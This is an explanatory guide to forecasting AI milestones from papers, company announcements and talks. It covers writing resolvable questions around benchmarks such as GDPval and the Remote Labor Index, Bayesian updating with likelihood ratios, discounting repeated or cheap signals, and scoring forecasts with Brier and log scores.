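# Predicting AI milestones from research papers, company strategy and expert talks

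## What a milestone prediction is and how one is made from reading

A milestone prediction is a claim that some AI achievement or effect, the milestone, will happen by a given date. In an early example, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in written conversation, and estimated a 30% pass rate by 2000. Current predictions are more often about test scores, products, revenue or jobs. Many come from people who follow the field through research papers, company announcements, newsletters and interviews, and then publish a list of what they expect by a certain year.

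Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. They sort predictions into four types: dated milestones, scenarios (if human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow), plans (scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce an AI) and general claims about the field (AI first needs a new theory of knowledge). Only a dated milestone becomes true or false on a known day, so forecasters who want to check their record write predictions in that form.

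A prediction's resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, that decide whether it came true. A question "resolves" yes or no under these rules. Many AI questions rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems get a score. A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that top systems often come close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, which gives a crude starting point for predicting how systems will score on a new one.

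Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred unrelated events, about seventy of them happen. A single outcome is almost no evidence of whether someone is well calibrated. Forecasting tournaments are contests where many people put probabilities on the same questions, and a superforecaster is a person selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments.

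### Four kinds of reading

The literature on AI and office work has examples of all four kinds of source that forecasters use.

A primary research paper reports a measurement and the conditions under which the researchers made it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark of real freelance projects, and used it to test AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. That figure applies only to the models and set-up tested, and it is not evidence about whether anyone will pay for the work.

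An expert's review compares several papers and can reveal weaknesses that a headline number hides. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the RLI with two other tests of paid work. They pointed out that the first RLI runs gave each model one hour in total and little of the relevant software, so the early scores may have been too low. After the RLI team fixed both problems, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. A review can't cover anything that happens after it is written. The top RLI score in Brand and Burnham's February review was 4%, and by July it was about four times that. Large official reviews have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues record that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two updates before the end of the year.

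Company announcements have the newest numbers, but the company chooses which ones to publish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) presents quite different kinds of evidence together, including a score of 84.9% on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, a list of the subscribers who get the model, praise from early customers, and the fact that more than 85% of OpenAI's staff use its coding agent every week. The German technology outlet Heise points out in *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* that several of the tests have no scores for competing models, and that on one internal coding test OpenAI compared the model only with its own predecessor. When a company announces a strategy instead of a result, readers learn what it intends to do, but seldom how likely it thinks a delay is.

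Talks and interviews can reveal what insiders expect before they publish it. When GDPval came out in September 2025, OpenAI's evaluations lead, Tejal Patwardhan, was encouraged by the rate of progress, according to a TechCrunch interview that BusinessGhana reprinted as *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. That reaction came with no date, threshold or probability, so a forecaster has to supply all three. Press coverage can also go further than the result it reports. Axios titled its 2025 article *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, but experts had rated the best model's output as good as or better than a professional's only 47.6% of the time.

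### From a claim to a probability

The forecaster extracts a claim, restates it as a question with a date, and names who will resolve it and from what source. The forecaster then starts from a base rate or trend, adjusts for the evidence, and records a probability. Suppose that at the end of October 2025 someone has just read the Axios article and the RLI paper, and follows these steps with the claim "agents will soon do office work".

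Extraction means finding what a claim rules out. Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version, and warn against exaggerating an opponent's claim or understating one's own. This version is often weaker than the claim first sounded. One of their examples is a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The proof is compatible with a program that beats people in every situation a person will ever meet, even though it seems to rule out AI. Claims can also be ambiguous. "Do office work" could mean holding down a job or producing pieces of work as good as a professional's. The forecaster uses the second meaning because it is much easier to check.

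Next comes the wording. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks authors to define their terms, name an authoritative source, and provide for edge cases and for the source disappearing. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also include a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant, shown the question, say definitively whether it came true? "Agents will soon do office work" fails on "agents", "soon", "do" and "office work". Here are two versions that pass, or nearly:

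- **Version A.** By 31 July 2026, will OpenAI publish a GDPval result in which an AI system wins or ties against human professionals at least 75% of the time?
- **Version B.** By 31 July 2026, will the makers of the Remote Labor Index publish a result in which human evaluators rate an AI agent's work at least as good as the professional's on at least 75% of projects?

Both versions have the same threshold and date, and either is a fair reading of the claim. Version A resolves yes, because OpenAI published a score of 84.9% for GPT‑5.5 on 23 April. Version B resolves no. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the RLI, reports 6.3% for the same model and 15.8% for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

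The tasks explain much of the difference. According to Brand and Burnham, GDPval tasks take a professional seven hours on average and are mostly research and writing, while RLI projects average 29 hours and include animation, 3D models and music. Version A is closer to office work in subject matter, but Version B is closer to a finished job because clients paid for the projects. Neither test includes the back-and-forth of ordinary work, because the system gets one prompt with everything it needs and hands in one set of files. Brand and Burnham therefore expected high scores to lead workers to delegate and check, and did not take them as a sign that whole jobs would be automated.

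The source named in a question's resolution criteria can decide the outcome. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the question resolved no because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. In another case, two people bet in 2016 on restaurants selling cultured meat, and by late 2021 they needed an arbiter to settle what "regularly sells" and "restaurant" meant. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* recommends naming in advance the document that would prove the event.

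Even a named document can change. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both gave Fable 5's July score as 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's page now gives 15.8%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported at the time, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the score would be 14.6% if the model failed all the rest. Since 38 successes out of 240 would give 15.8%, the evaluators probably finished the set later. A question with a 16% threshold could have resolved yes on the first figure or no on the second, unless its author had said which version of the page counts.

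The words "human evaluators" in version B matter for a similar reason. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT‑5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

Version A has a trend to extend. The best model in the September 2025 results scored 47.6% on GDPval, while GPT‑4o, released about 15 months before those results, scored 13.7%. That is a rise of 34 points, or 2.3 points a month. Ten more months at that pace would bring the score to about 70% by the end of July 2026, a little short of the threshold. Version B has no trend yet, only a score of 2.5%. Models often reach high scores on a benchmark within two years, but version B allows only nine months and the score starts near zero.

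Then the forecaster adjusts. OpenAI had built GDPval to track its own progress and had every reason to improve on it, which pushes version A up. Gains may get harder near the top of the scale, which pushes it down. There is also a way to be wrong that has nothing to do with AI: OpenAI might stop publishing GDPval scores. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* calls this kind of thing a trivial pathway, and its example is a question about superhuman play at the game Angry Birds whose answer depended mainly on whether anyone competent bothered to try. (How far each piece of evidence should move the number is a matter of likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is if the milestone will be met and if it will not.)

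Our forecaster might write 50% for version A and 1% for version B, with the date and the reasons. These figures are only illustrative, but the forecaster has to record some figure before the outcome is known and leave the wording unchanged afterwards. The straight line rose too slowly, reaching only about 63% in late April, when the published score was 84.9%.

The threshold was a choice too. Version A would have been almost certain to resolve yes at 50%, since the best model was only 2.4 points away. Version B had almost no chance at 75%. Parallel Forecast recommends setting thresholds where the uncertainty is greatest, which for the RLI was probably nearer 10%, and version B would have resolved yes at that level.

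### Shown once, released, widely used

Both versions are about what a system can do in a test. A claim about office work could also be about what companies can buy or what happens in offices, and these are easy to confuse in a list of predictions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows, and when it starts to measurably affect society. Splitting deployment into release and use makes predictions easier to check.

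A single announcement can cover several stages, as the one for GPT‑5.5 does. It reports that an internal version of the model, with custom tools, helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before some kind of order has to appear in it. This capability was shown once, with a set-up that customers did not have. Paying subscribers began to get the model on 23 April, and developers got it a day later through the API, the interface for building it into other software. Anyone writing a question about "release by 23 April" would therefore need to specify which group of users they meant.

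Wide use is the hardest of these to measure, because the result depends on who is counted and what they are asked. The U.S. Census Bureau runs a large survey of businesses every two weeks. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) reports that 10% of firms used AI in September 2025 and 17.3% in November, but these figures are not comparable because the Bureau had changed the question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function. Under the new wording, use stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and had reached 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the Bureau changed the wording again after an executive order and has asked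 about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October. Predictions tied to this series without a fall-back rule are now hard to resolve.

Other ways of counting give very different answers for much the same months:

| What is counted | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
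| US workers using generative AI for work | 41% | Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, as reported by executives | 69% | Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI* |

The claim "most firms use AI" is therefore true by the last row but false by the first. Firm size probably explains some of the gap, since large firms use AI more and most firms are small. Use can also be shallow. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

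The delay between one stage and the next varies widely. Sarma and colleagues cite American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted, and ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months. So a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

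### Other ways to forecast AI

Predicting from reading is the quickest and most personal method. Surveys of researchers collect many specialists' answers to the same questions, though small changes in wording can shift those answers by decades. Tournaments and prediction markets combine many people's forecasts and do well on precise, short-term questions. Quantitative models extrapolate from computing power, spending or past scores, which forces their builders to state assumptions that others can challenge. A careful reader borrows from all of these methods, and may start from a survey median or a market price instead of a trend line. This is worthwhile because Armstrong and colleagues judged model-based predictions better than those based on judgement alone, and saw no difference between experts' and non-experts' guesses in their collection of predicted dates for human-level AI.

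## How far a source should move a forecast

In the office-work example, the forecaster adjusted the probability after each piece of evidence without a rule for how much. Bayes' theorem provides that rule. It takes the probability before the evidence, called the prior, and gives the probability after it, called the posterior.

The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. In this form:

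posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the milestone will happen) / P(evidence, if it won't)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes the likelihood ratio as how much better a hypothesis predicts the data than its negation does. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

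Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance, and the company working on it then announces that it will reach it by December. The forecaster thinks the probability of this announcement is 0.8 if the milestone will happen and 0.4 if it won't. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so the odds double from 1/4 to 1/2 and the forecast rises to 33%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 milestones like this one, 20 will happen and 80 won't. The company announces 16 of the 20 and 32 of the 80, so 16 of its 48 announcements, or a third, come true.

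How far a likelihood ratio of 2 moves a forecast depends on the starting probability. It would raise version A of the office-work question from 50% to 67%, but version B only from 1% to 2%.

How far a company's announcement should move a forecast depends on how likely the company would be to make it if it were going to succeed, compared with if it were going to fail. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio is 2 and the announcement should double the odds of success. The second probability is easy to overlook. If it were also 0.8, the ratio would be 1 and the announcement shouldn't change the forecast, however well it fits with success.

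An author's fame should affect a forecast only if that author's statements are more closely tied to the outcome than other people's. Armstrong and colleagues warn about the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who is good at one thing is good at others, and they expect chief executives to be no more accurate about AI than anyone else. They recommend reading a non-expert's prediction without knowing who made it. If that isn't possible, they suggest imagining that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and checking whether one's opinion of it changes.

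### One result, three reports

Suppose a lab publishes a paper, the company writes a post about it, and the lead researcher describes it in a talk a week later. A forecaster who starts at 20% and gives each source a likelihood ratio of 2 multiplies the odds by 8, from 1/4 to 2, which raises the forecast to 67%. But all three sources report the same result. If the post and the talk add nothing to the paper, the forecast should rise only to 33%.

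The paper, the company's post about it and the talk are not independent evidence. Once the forecaster has counted the paper, the likelihood ratio for the post should compare how probable the post is *given the paper* if the milestone will happen and if it won't. A company that posts about all its papers would have posted either way, so the ratio is 1 and the forecast shouldn't move. If the talk contains something new, such as that the result took forty attempts, that detail gets its own ratio, which could well be below 1 and lower the forecast.

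Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives a logarithmic version of the formula, in which updates add instead of multiplying. In base 2, odds of 1 to 4 are −2, even odds are 0, and a result with a likelihood ratio of 2 adds 1. Counting that result once moves a forecast from −2 to −1, or odds of 1 to 2. Counting it three times moves the forecast past even odds to +1, or odds of 2 to 1.

People make this mistake even when they can see the overlap. For *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2013), Enke and Zimmermann paid people for accurate guesses of how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced a noisy estimate. One group saw computer A's estimate and three reports, each of which averaged A's estimate with one other computer's. In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so this group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the reports were made, so they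 could recover the original estimates (if 6 is the average of 12 and another number, that number is 0) and average them to get 7.75. Averaging the four numbers on the screen gives about 9.9, because it counts computer A's estimate too often.

Many participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments treated overlapping reports as roughly independent, and substantially raising the stakes didn't make them more accurate. Their guesses were too high when the shared estimate was high and too low when it was low, so a disappointing AI result that ten newsletters repeat can pull a forecast down too far. In their model, the expected error also grows with the number of overlapping signals, so people who read many sources that repeat the same result may make larger errors.

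Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2018) found much the same thing with news articles in *Any consensus will do*. They split 240 people into three groups. One group read one article predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it wouldn't. The other two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. When the four optimistic articles cited four different experts, readers were 15 points more confident in the optimistic view, on a 100-point scale, than the group that read one article on each side. When all four cited the same expert, readers were still 13 points more confident. They could pick out the experts they had read about at better than chance, so they hadn't simply missed the repetition.

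Yousif and colleagues acknowledge that these readers had some justification, since four journalists might each have checked the expert's claim. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with student essays, whose writers could not have checked it, and the difference between one source and four was only 0.2 points. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports the same failure across four experiments.

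The psychologists Kahneman and Klein explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people's confidence often depends more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is, so flimsy but repetitive evidence makes them too sure. A forecaster can avoid this by tracing each source back to the underlying result before assigning a likelihood ratio. For example, the Center for AI Safety, Import AI and The Decoder all reported the July 2026 Remote Labor Index score, which came from a single test.

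### Papers, talks and reviews

The main problem with papers is that readers see only the experiments someone chose to publish. Suppose a team that tries a new training method has a 50% chance of a striking result if the method works in general, and a 5% chance of one by luck if it doesn't. A forecaster who picked one team in advance and then saw it succeed should use a likelihood ratio of 10. But if ten teams tried the method independently and only the successful ones published, a forecaster who reads one of their papers has learned only that at least one team succeeded. The probability of that is 99.9% if the method works and 40% if it doesn't, so the ratio is about 2.5. A forecaster who started with a 20% probability that the method works should move to 71% in the first case and 38% in the second, even though the paper could be the same in both. This is one reason to prefer evaluators who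 commit to publishing every score.

How far a talk should move a forecast depends on the audience. The forecaster has to estimate how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim to that audience while privately thinking the milestone unlikely. Someone trying to raise money or hire engineers has reasons to sound confident. Statements that hurt the speaker are usually stronger evidence. If a chief executive tells investors that a product will be late, the forecast probability of an on-time launch should drop sharply, because executives rarely say that when a product is on schedule.

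Speakers may also misremember their own past forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues note that people unconsciously edit their memories and come to believe they were right all along. They recommend using only the prediction as its author wrote it at the time and ignoring later clarifications. They also raise the possibility, based on a single data point, that experts who choose to publish predictions have different views from the rest of their field.

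A forecaster who has already counted the ten papers in a review should add only what the reviewer contributes, such as Brand and Burnham's observation that the first Remote Labor Index runs gave each model just one hour. Someone who hasn't read the papers can use the review in their place, but has to consider how the reviewer chose them. In a large field, a reviewer can find ten papers in favour of almost any view, right or wrong, so the number of supporting papers may have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The number is more informative if the reviewer states a search rule and reports everything the search found. Even a fair reviewer can end up with a slanted collection. For example, if sceptics put dates on their views less often than enthusiasts do, a review of dated predictions will lean towards early dates.

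### Cheap statements and costly commitments

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when a listener can still learn from such a statement. In the paper's example, Sally knows her own ability, and a company called Rayco has to decide whether to give her a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would prefer the demanding job when her ability is high and the easy one when it is low, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays more and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, so her claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.

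In intermediate cases, Sally wants Rayco to think she is somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she ends up in a job she can't do. Only a vague claim can then be credible, and the more she wants to exaggerate, the vaguer it has to be.

An AI company that is raising money has a reason to exaggerate, much like the Sally who wants the better-paid job. When the same company tells customers when it will switch off an old model, its interests are much closer to theirs, because a wrong date would annoy them. The two statements therefore deserve quite different likelihood ratios, although they come from the same source. Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less than game theory implies, and to question each other less. So a company's boast probably has a ratio a little above 1, and readers probably overestimate it.

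*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) has a useful test for signals from AI developers, which is how hard it is to send the signal without doing the thing it stands for. An easily faked signal is nearly as probable when the milestone won't happen as when it will, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The paper also covers how a signal's meaning changes over time when people have bad incentives. Benchmark scores can lose meaning this way, because a high score on a test is weaker evidence of general ability once companies start training models with that test in mind.

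A launch usually combines several signals. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a hypothetical company selling its shares with an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast that its bankers have reviewed, and an impressive demonstration of new technology. An auditor could have refused to sign false accounts, but the company picks its own demonstration. It makes sense to give each signal its own ratio, and to do the same with an AI launch that mixes test scores with customers' praise.

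Actions can be stronger evidence than any of this. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a brief in 2023 on costly signals in AI, meaning statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to follow through. CSET lists four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment, for example to test AI models, so that backing down damages the sender's reputation.
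- **Sunk costs** come at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, as with continued verification of AI systems.
- **Reducible costs** also come up front, but the sender can offset them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

A signed contract for chips or electricity is a sunk cost if the company pays at once, and closer to an installment cost if it pays over several years. Suppose the prior is 20% that a company will train a model ten times larger than its current one by the end of next year. The chance that it talks about such a plan might be 90% if it will train the model and 80% if it won't. That likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the talk raises the forecast to 22%. The chance that it signs a non-refundable contract for the necessary data centre might be 60% if it will train the model and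 15% if it won't. That ratio is 4, so the contract alone would raise the forecast from 20% to 50%.

A large spending commitment isn't necessarily strong evidence. A company that doubts its own plan has to expect to lose more by making the commitment than one that believes in it, and an exit clause or a supplier's loan can remove most of the potential loss. The strength of the evidence also depends on the milestone. A contract shows what a company expects and can pay for, but the company may be wrong. A data-centre contract is therefore good evidence that a larger model will exist, but much weaker evidence that the model will be able to do office work.

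### What silence is worth

Companies also choose what to leave out. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes an argument known as unravelling, which goes back to a 1981 paper by Milgrom. The firm with the best news publishes it. Everyone then knows that the silent firms have worse news, so the firm with the second-best news gains by publishing too, and then the third. Eventually they all publish, because people would assume that a silent firm had the worst news.

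Real disclosure is much less complete than this. Most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to. A silent firm may have no news, or may not know what its audience would like to hear, and an AI lab may keep quiet about a good result so that competitors don't copy it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a simple game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what was missing.

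A missing score is stronger evidence when the company usually reports that benchmark. Suppose a lab has published its score on a benchmark with every recent model, then launches a new model without publishing one. The forecaster thinks the lab would omit the score with probability 0.1 if it was above the threshold in the question and 0.5 if it was below. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, which lowers a 50% forecast that the score is above the threshold to 17%. If the lab never reports that benchmark, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays the same.

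### When expert judgement should be good

When the evidence is just an expert's opinion, its ratio depends on whether experts can be good at this kind of question. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the nature of the task matters most. They reproduce the psychologist James Shanteau's list of conditions under which experts tend to do well, which include getting feedback, being able to break the problem into parts, and seeing similar cases repeatedly. Feedback is especially important, and performance drops sharply when it is slow or missing.

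AI milestones differ a great deal on these conditions:

| Condition | A benchmark score next year | Human-level AI, or most jobs automated |
|---|---|---|
| Fast feedback | Good: companies and evaluators publish new scores throughout the year | Poor: the forecaster may wait decades for a single outcome |
| Decomposable problem | Fairly good: past trend, expected releases, the tasks that models still fail | Partial: a forecaster can list components, but nobody knows whether the list is complete |
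| Repeated cases | Good: many earlier benchmarks have gone from low scores to high ones | Poor: it has never happened, so there are only analogies |

Forecasting next year's benchmark scores doesn't meet all of Shanteau's conditions for good expert judgment. Experts do better when the subject is stable and worse when they have to predict behaviour, but AI methods change quickly and a published score depends partly on a company's decisions. Still, an expert who has watched scores rise on many benchmarks has had a chance to learn from them. The forecasters whose 95 predicted dates for human-level AI appear in *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) had no earlier case to learn from.

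Kahneman and Klein reach a similar position, arguing that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain useful cues and enough practice to learn them. An experienced firefighter, for example, can have good hunches about whether a building will collapse. The experts in Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasts were no better at long-range prediction than untrained newspaper readers, which Kahneman and Klein attribute to the task, since they think it is impossible. They also point out that expertise tends to be uneven even within a profession. Weather forecasters are better at predicting ordinary temperatures and rain than hail. Similarly, an excellent record of predicting AI test scores a year ahead doesn't show that a researcher can predict when most jobs will be automated.

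A long-range forecast is also harder when the milestone depends on a new idea. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where people can reach a goal with more work and resources, from "insight", where they need something unexpected. Grind is fairly predictable. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still unsolved in 2014, and they asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. They argue that if building human-level AI is as difficult as that, predicted dates for it need much wider error bars.

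Good credentials don't make a forecast reliable when the conditions for forecasting are bad. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, included people who had built computers and had a strong record of solving related problems. Their proposal was careful and divided the problem into parts. But they expected ten people to make significant progress in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, and they were badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the time would fade. Armstrong and colleagues concede that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus.

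### Where the ratios come from

One objection to this method is that the ratios are guesses. Nobody measured the 0.8 and the 0.4 in the first example. A forecaster who wants to believe the company can choose 0.8 and 0.1 instead and reach 67% from a single announcement, using a calculation that looks just as sound.

This complaint is fair when someone makes up a likelihood ratio on the spot, but a ratio is often easier to check than a prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people with different priors can still agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence if they know how often such evidence appears when the hypothesis is true. Doctors, for example, use records to calculate a diagnostic test's likelihood ratio, dividing the share of sick patients who test positive by the share of healthy patients who do.

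A forecaster can do the same calculation for a company. If the company had announced 16 of 20 past milestones that happened and 8 of 20 that didn't, the rates would be 0.8 and 0.4, and the ratio would be 2. The list of milestones has to come from somewhere other than the company's announcements, such as old questions on a forecasting platform, because the calculation also needs the milestones that the company never mentioned.

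In this record the company made 24 announcements and 16 came true, a success rate of 67%. Half of all the milestones in the record happened, so an announcement doubled the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. The next milestone it announced started with a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4. Doubling those odds gives 1:2, so the forecast should be 33% rather than 67%. The likelihood ratio of 2 can carry over to a case with a different prior, but the success rate can't because it depends on how often milestones in the record happened.

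With only forty cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 1.1 to 3.6, which would put the forecast anywhere from 22% to 47%. A company's record can also go out of date as its incentives change, and a good record on release dates may be little help in forecasting revenue.

Even rough ratios may help if the forecaster applies them consistently. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test scores. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements and tested it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because people given the same information twice often reach different conclusions. A forecaster might likewise do better by writing down one ratio for launch-day benchmark claims and using it every time, instead of judging each claim afresh.

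When there is no record at all, the forecaster can try several plausible ratios and see whether the choice matters. If every ratio between 1.1 and 3.6 leaves the forecast below 50%, they can call the milestone unlikely without knowing which ratio is right.

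## How predictions are scored

A likelihood ratio helps a forecaster choose a probability, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether that probability was a good one. To judge a forecaster, a grader scores each forecast and averages the scores over many forecasts.

Most graders use one of two scores. Let p be the stated probability and y the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't.

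Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Log score = average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower is better in both cases, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the log score has no upper limit. Here is a list of five predictions:

| Probability | Happened? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 0.223 |
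| 0.6 | no | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| 0.3 | yes | 0.49 | 1.204 |
| 0.1 | no | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| **Average** | | **0.182** | **0.511** |

Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25 and 0.693, so this forecaster did better on both. Almost all of the loss comes from the third and fourth predictions.

Published scores don't all follow these conventions. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the Brier score for weather forecasts and added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large as those from the version above. Metaculus reports log scores with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Most recent statistical work treats lower as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

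### Why honest probabilities score best

Giving forecasters as many points as the probability they put on what happened would reward them for exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a die. Someone who thinks a six has a 17% chance would average 0.72 points by saying so, but 0.80 by saying 5%. Under the log score, where lower is better, the honest 17% averages 0.45, while 5% averages 0.54 and 30% averages 0.51.

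The Brier score also rewards honesty, and a little algebra shows why. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term depends only on q, so the forecaster's choice of p doesn't affect it. The term (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. The expected log score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), also reaches its minimum only at p = q. Statisticians call such rules strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* and warn that several intuitively appealing rules are not strictly proper.

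The argument assumes that the grader always records the right outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that if some outcomes are recorded wrongly, forecasters can get better log scores by avoiding extreme probabilities. If a grader records 2% of outcomes wrongly at random, a forecaster who is 99.9% sure should say about 98%.

### When the choice of rule matters

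The two scores treat a confident mistake very differently. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score |
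|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |

The experts did better on both scores, but a forecaster who said 2.3% could make up the Brier gap of 0.12 on one other question, by saying 64% instead of 50% about something that then happens. The log gap of 1.32 is harder to make up. Saying 100% instead of 50% about something that then happens gains only 0.69, so the same forecaster would need nearly two such questions to catch up.

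The log score treats forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% as very different because one is almost four times the other, while the Brier score treats both as close to zero. The difference may matter a great deal to someone who has to prepare for unlikely events. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants to forecast such events.

A single answer can ruin a log score. Going from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. A forecast of 0% for something that happens scores infinity, and the average stays infinite no matter how good later forecasts are. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. Anyone who grades a published list that includes "certain" or "impossible" needs a similar limit, and should choose it before looking at the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score,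 the log score and calibration together, since none is good enough alone.

### Better than what?

A Brier score of 0.182 could be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones. A skill score compares the forecaster with a simple reference forecast on the same questions:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who only matches the reference has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. With always saying 50% as the reference, the five-item list has a skill of 1 − 0.182/0.25 = 0.27.

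A reference that gives every item 50% is weak, and a forecaster can beat it without knowing anything. Suppose the forecaster adds five things to the five-item list that almost everyone thinks are out of reach, gives each of them 2%, and none happens. The Brier score falls from 0.182 to 0.091 and the skill rises from 0.27 to 0.64. If the reference also gives the five new items 2%, the skill stays at 0.27.

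Even without padding, an average Brier score depends heavily on the mix of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions, and averages about 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the 50% questions, and averages about 0.10. The second gets the better score, although predicting every rare event might be far more useful. For the same reason, the US weather agency NOAA advises against comparing Brier scores from different samples.

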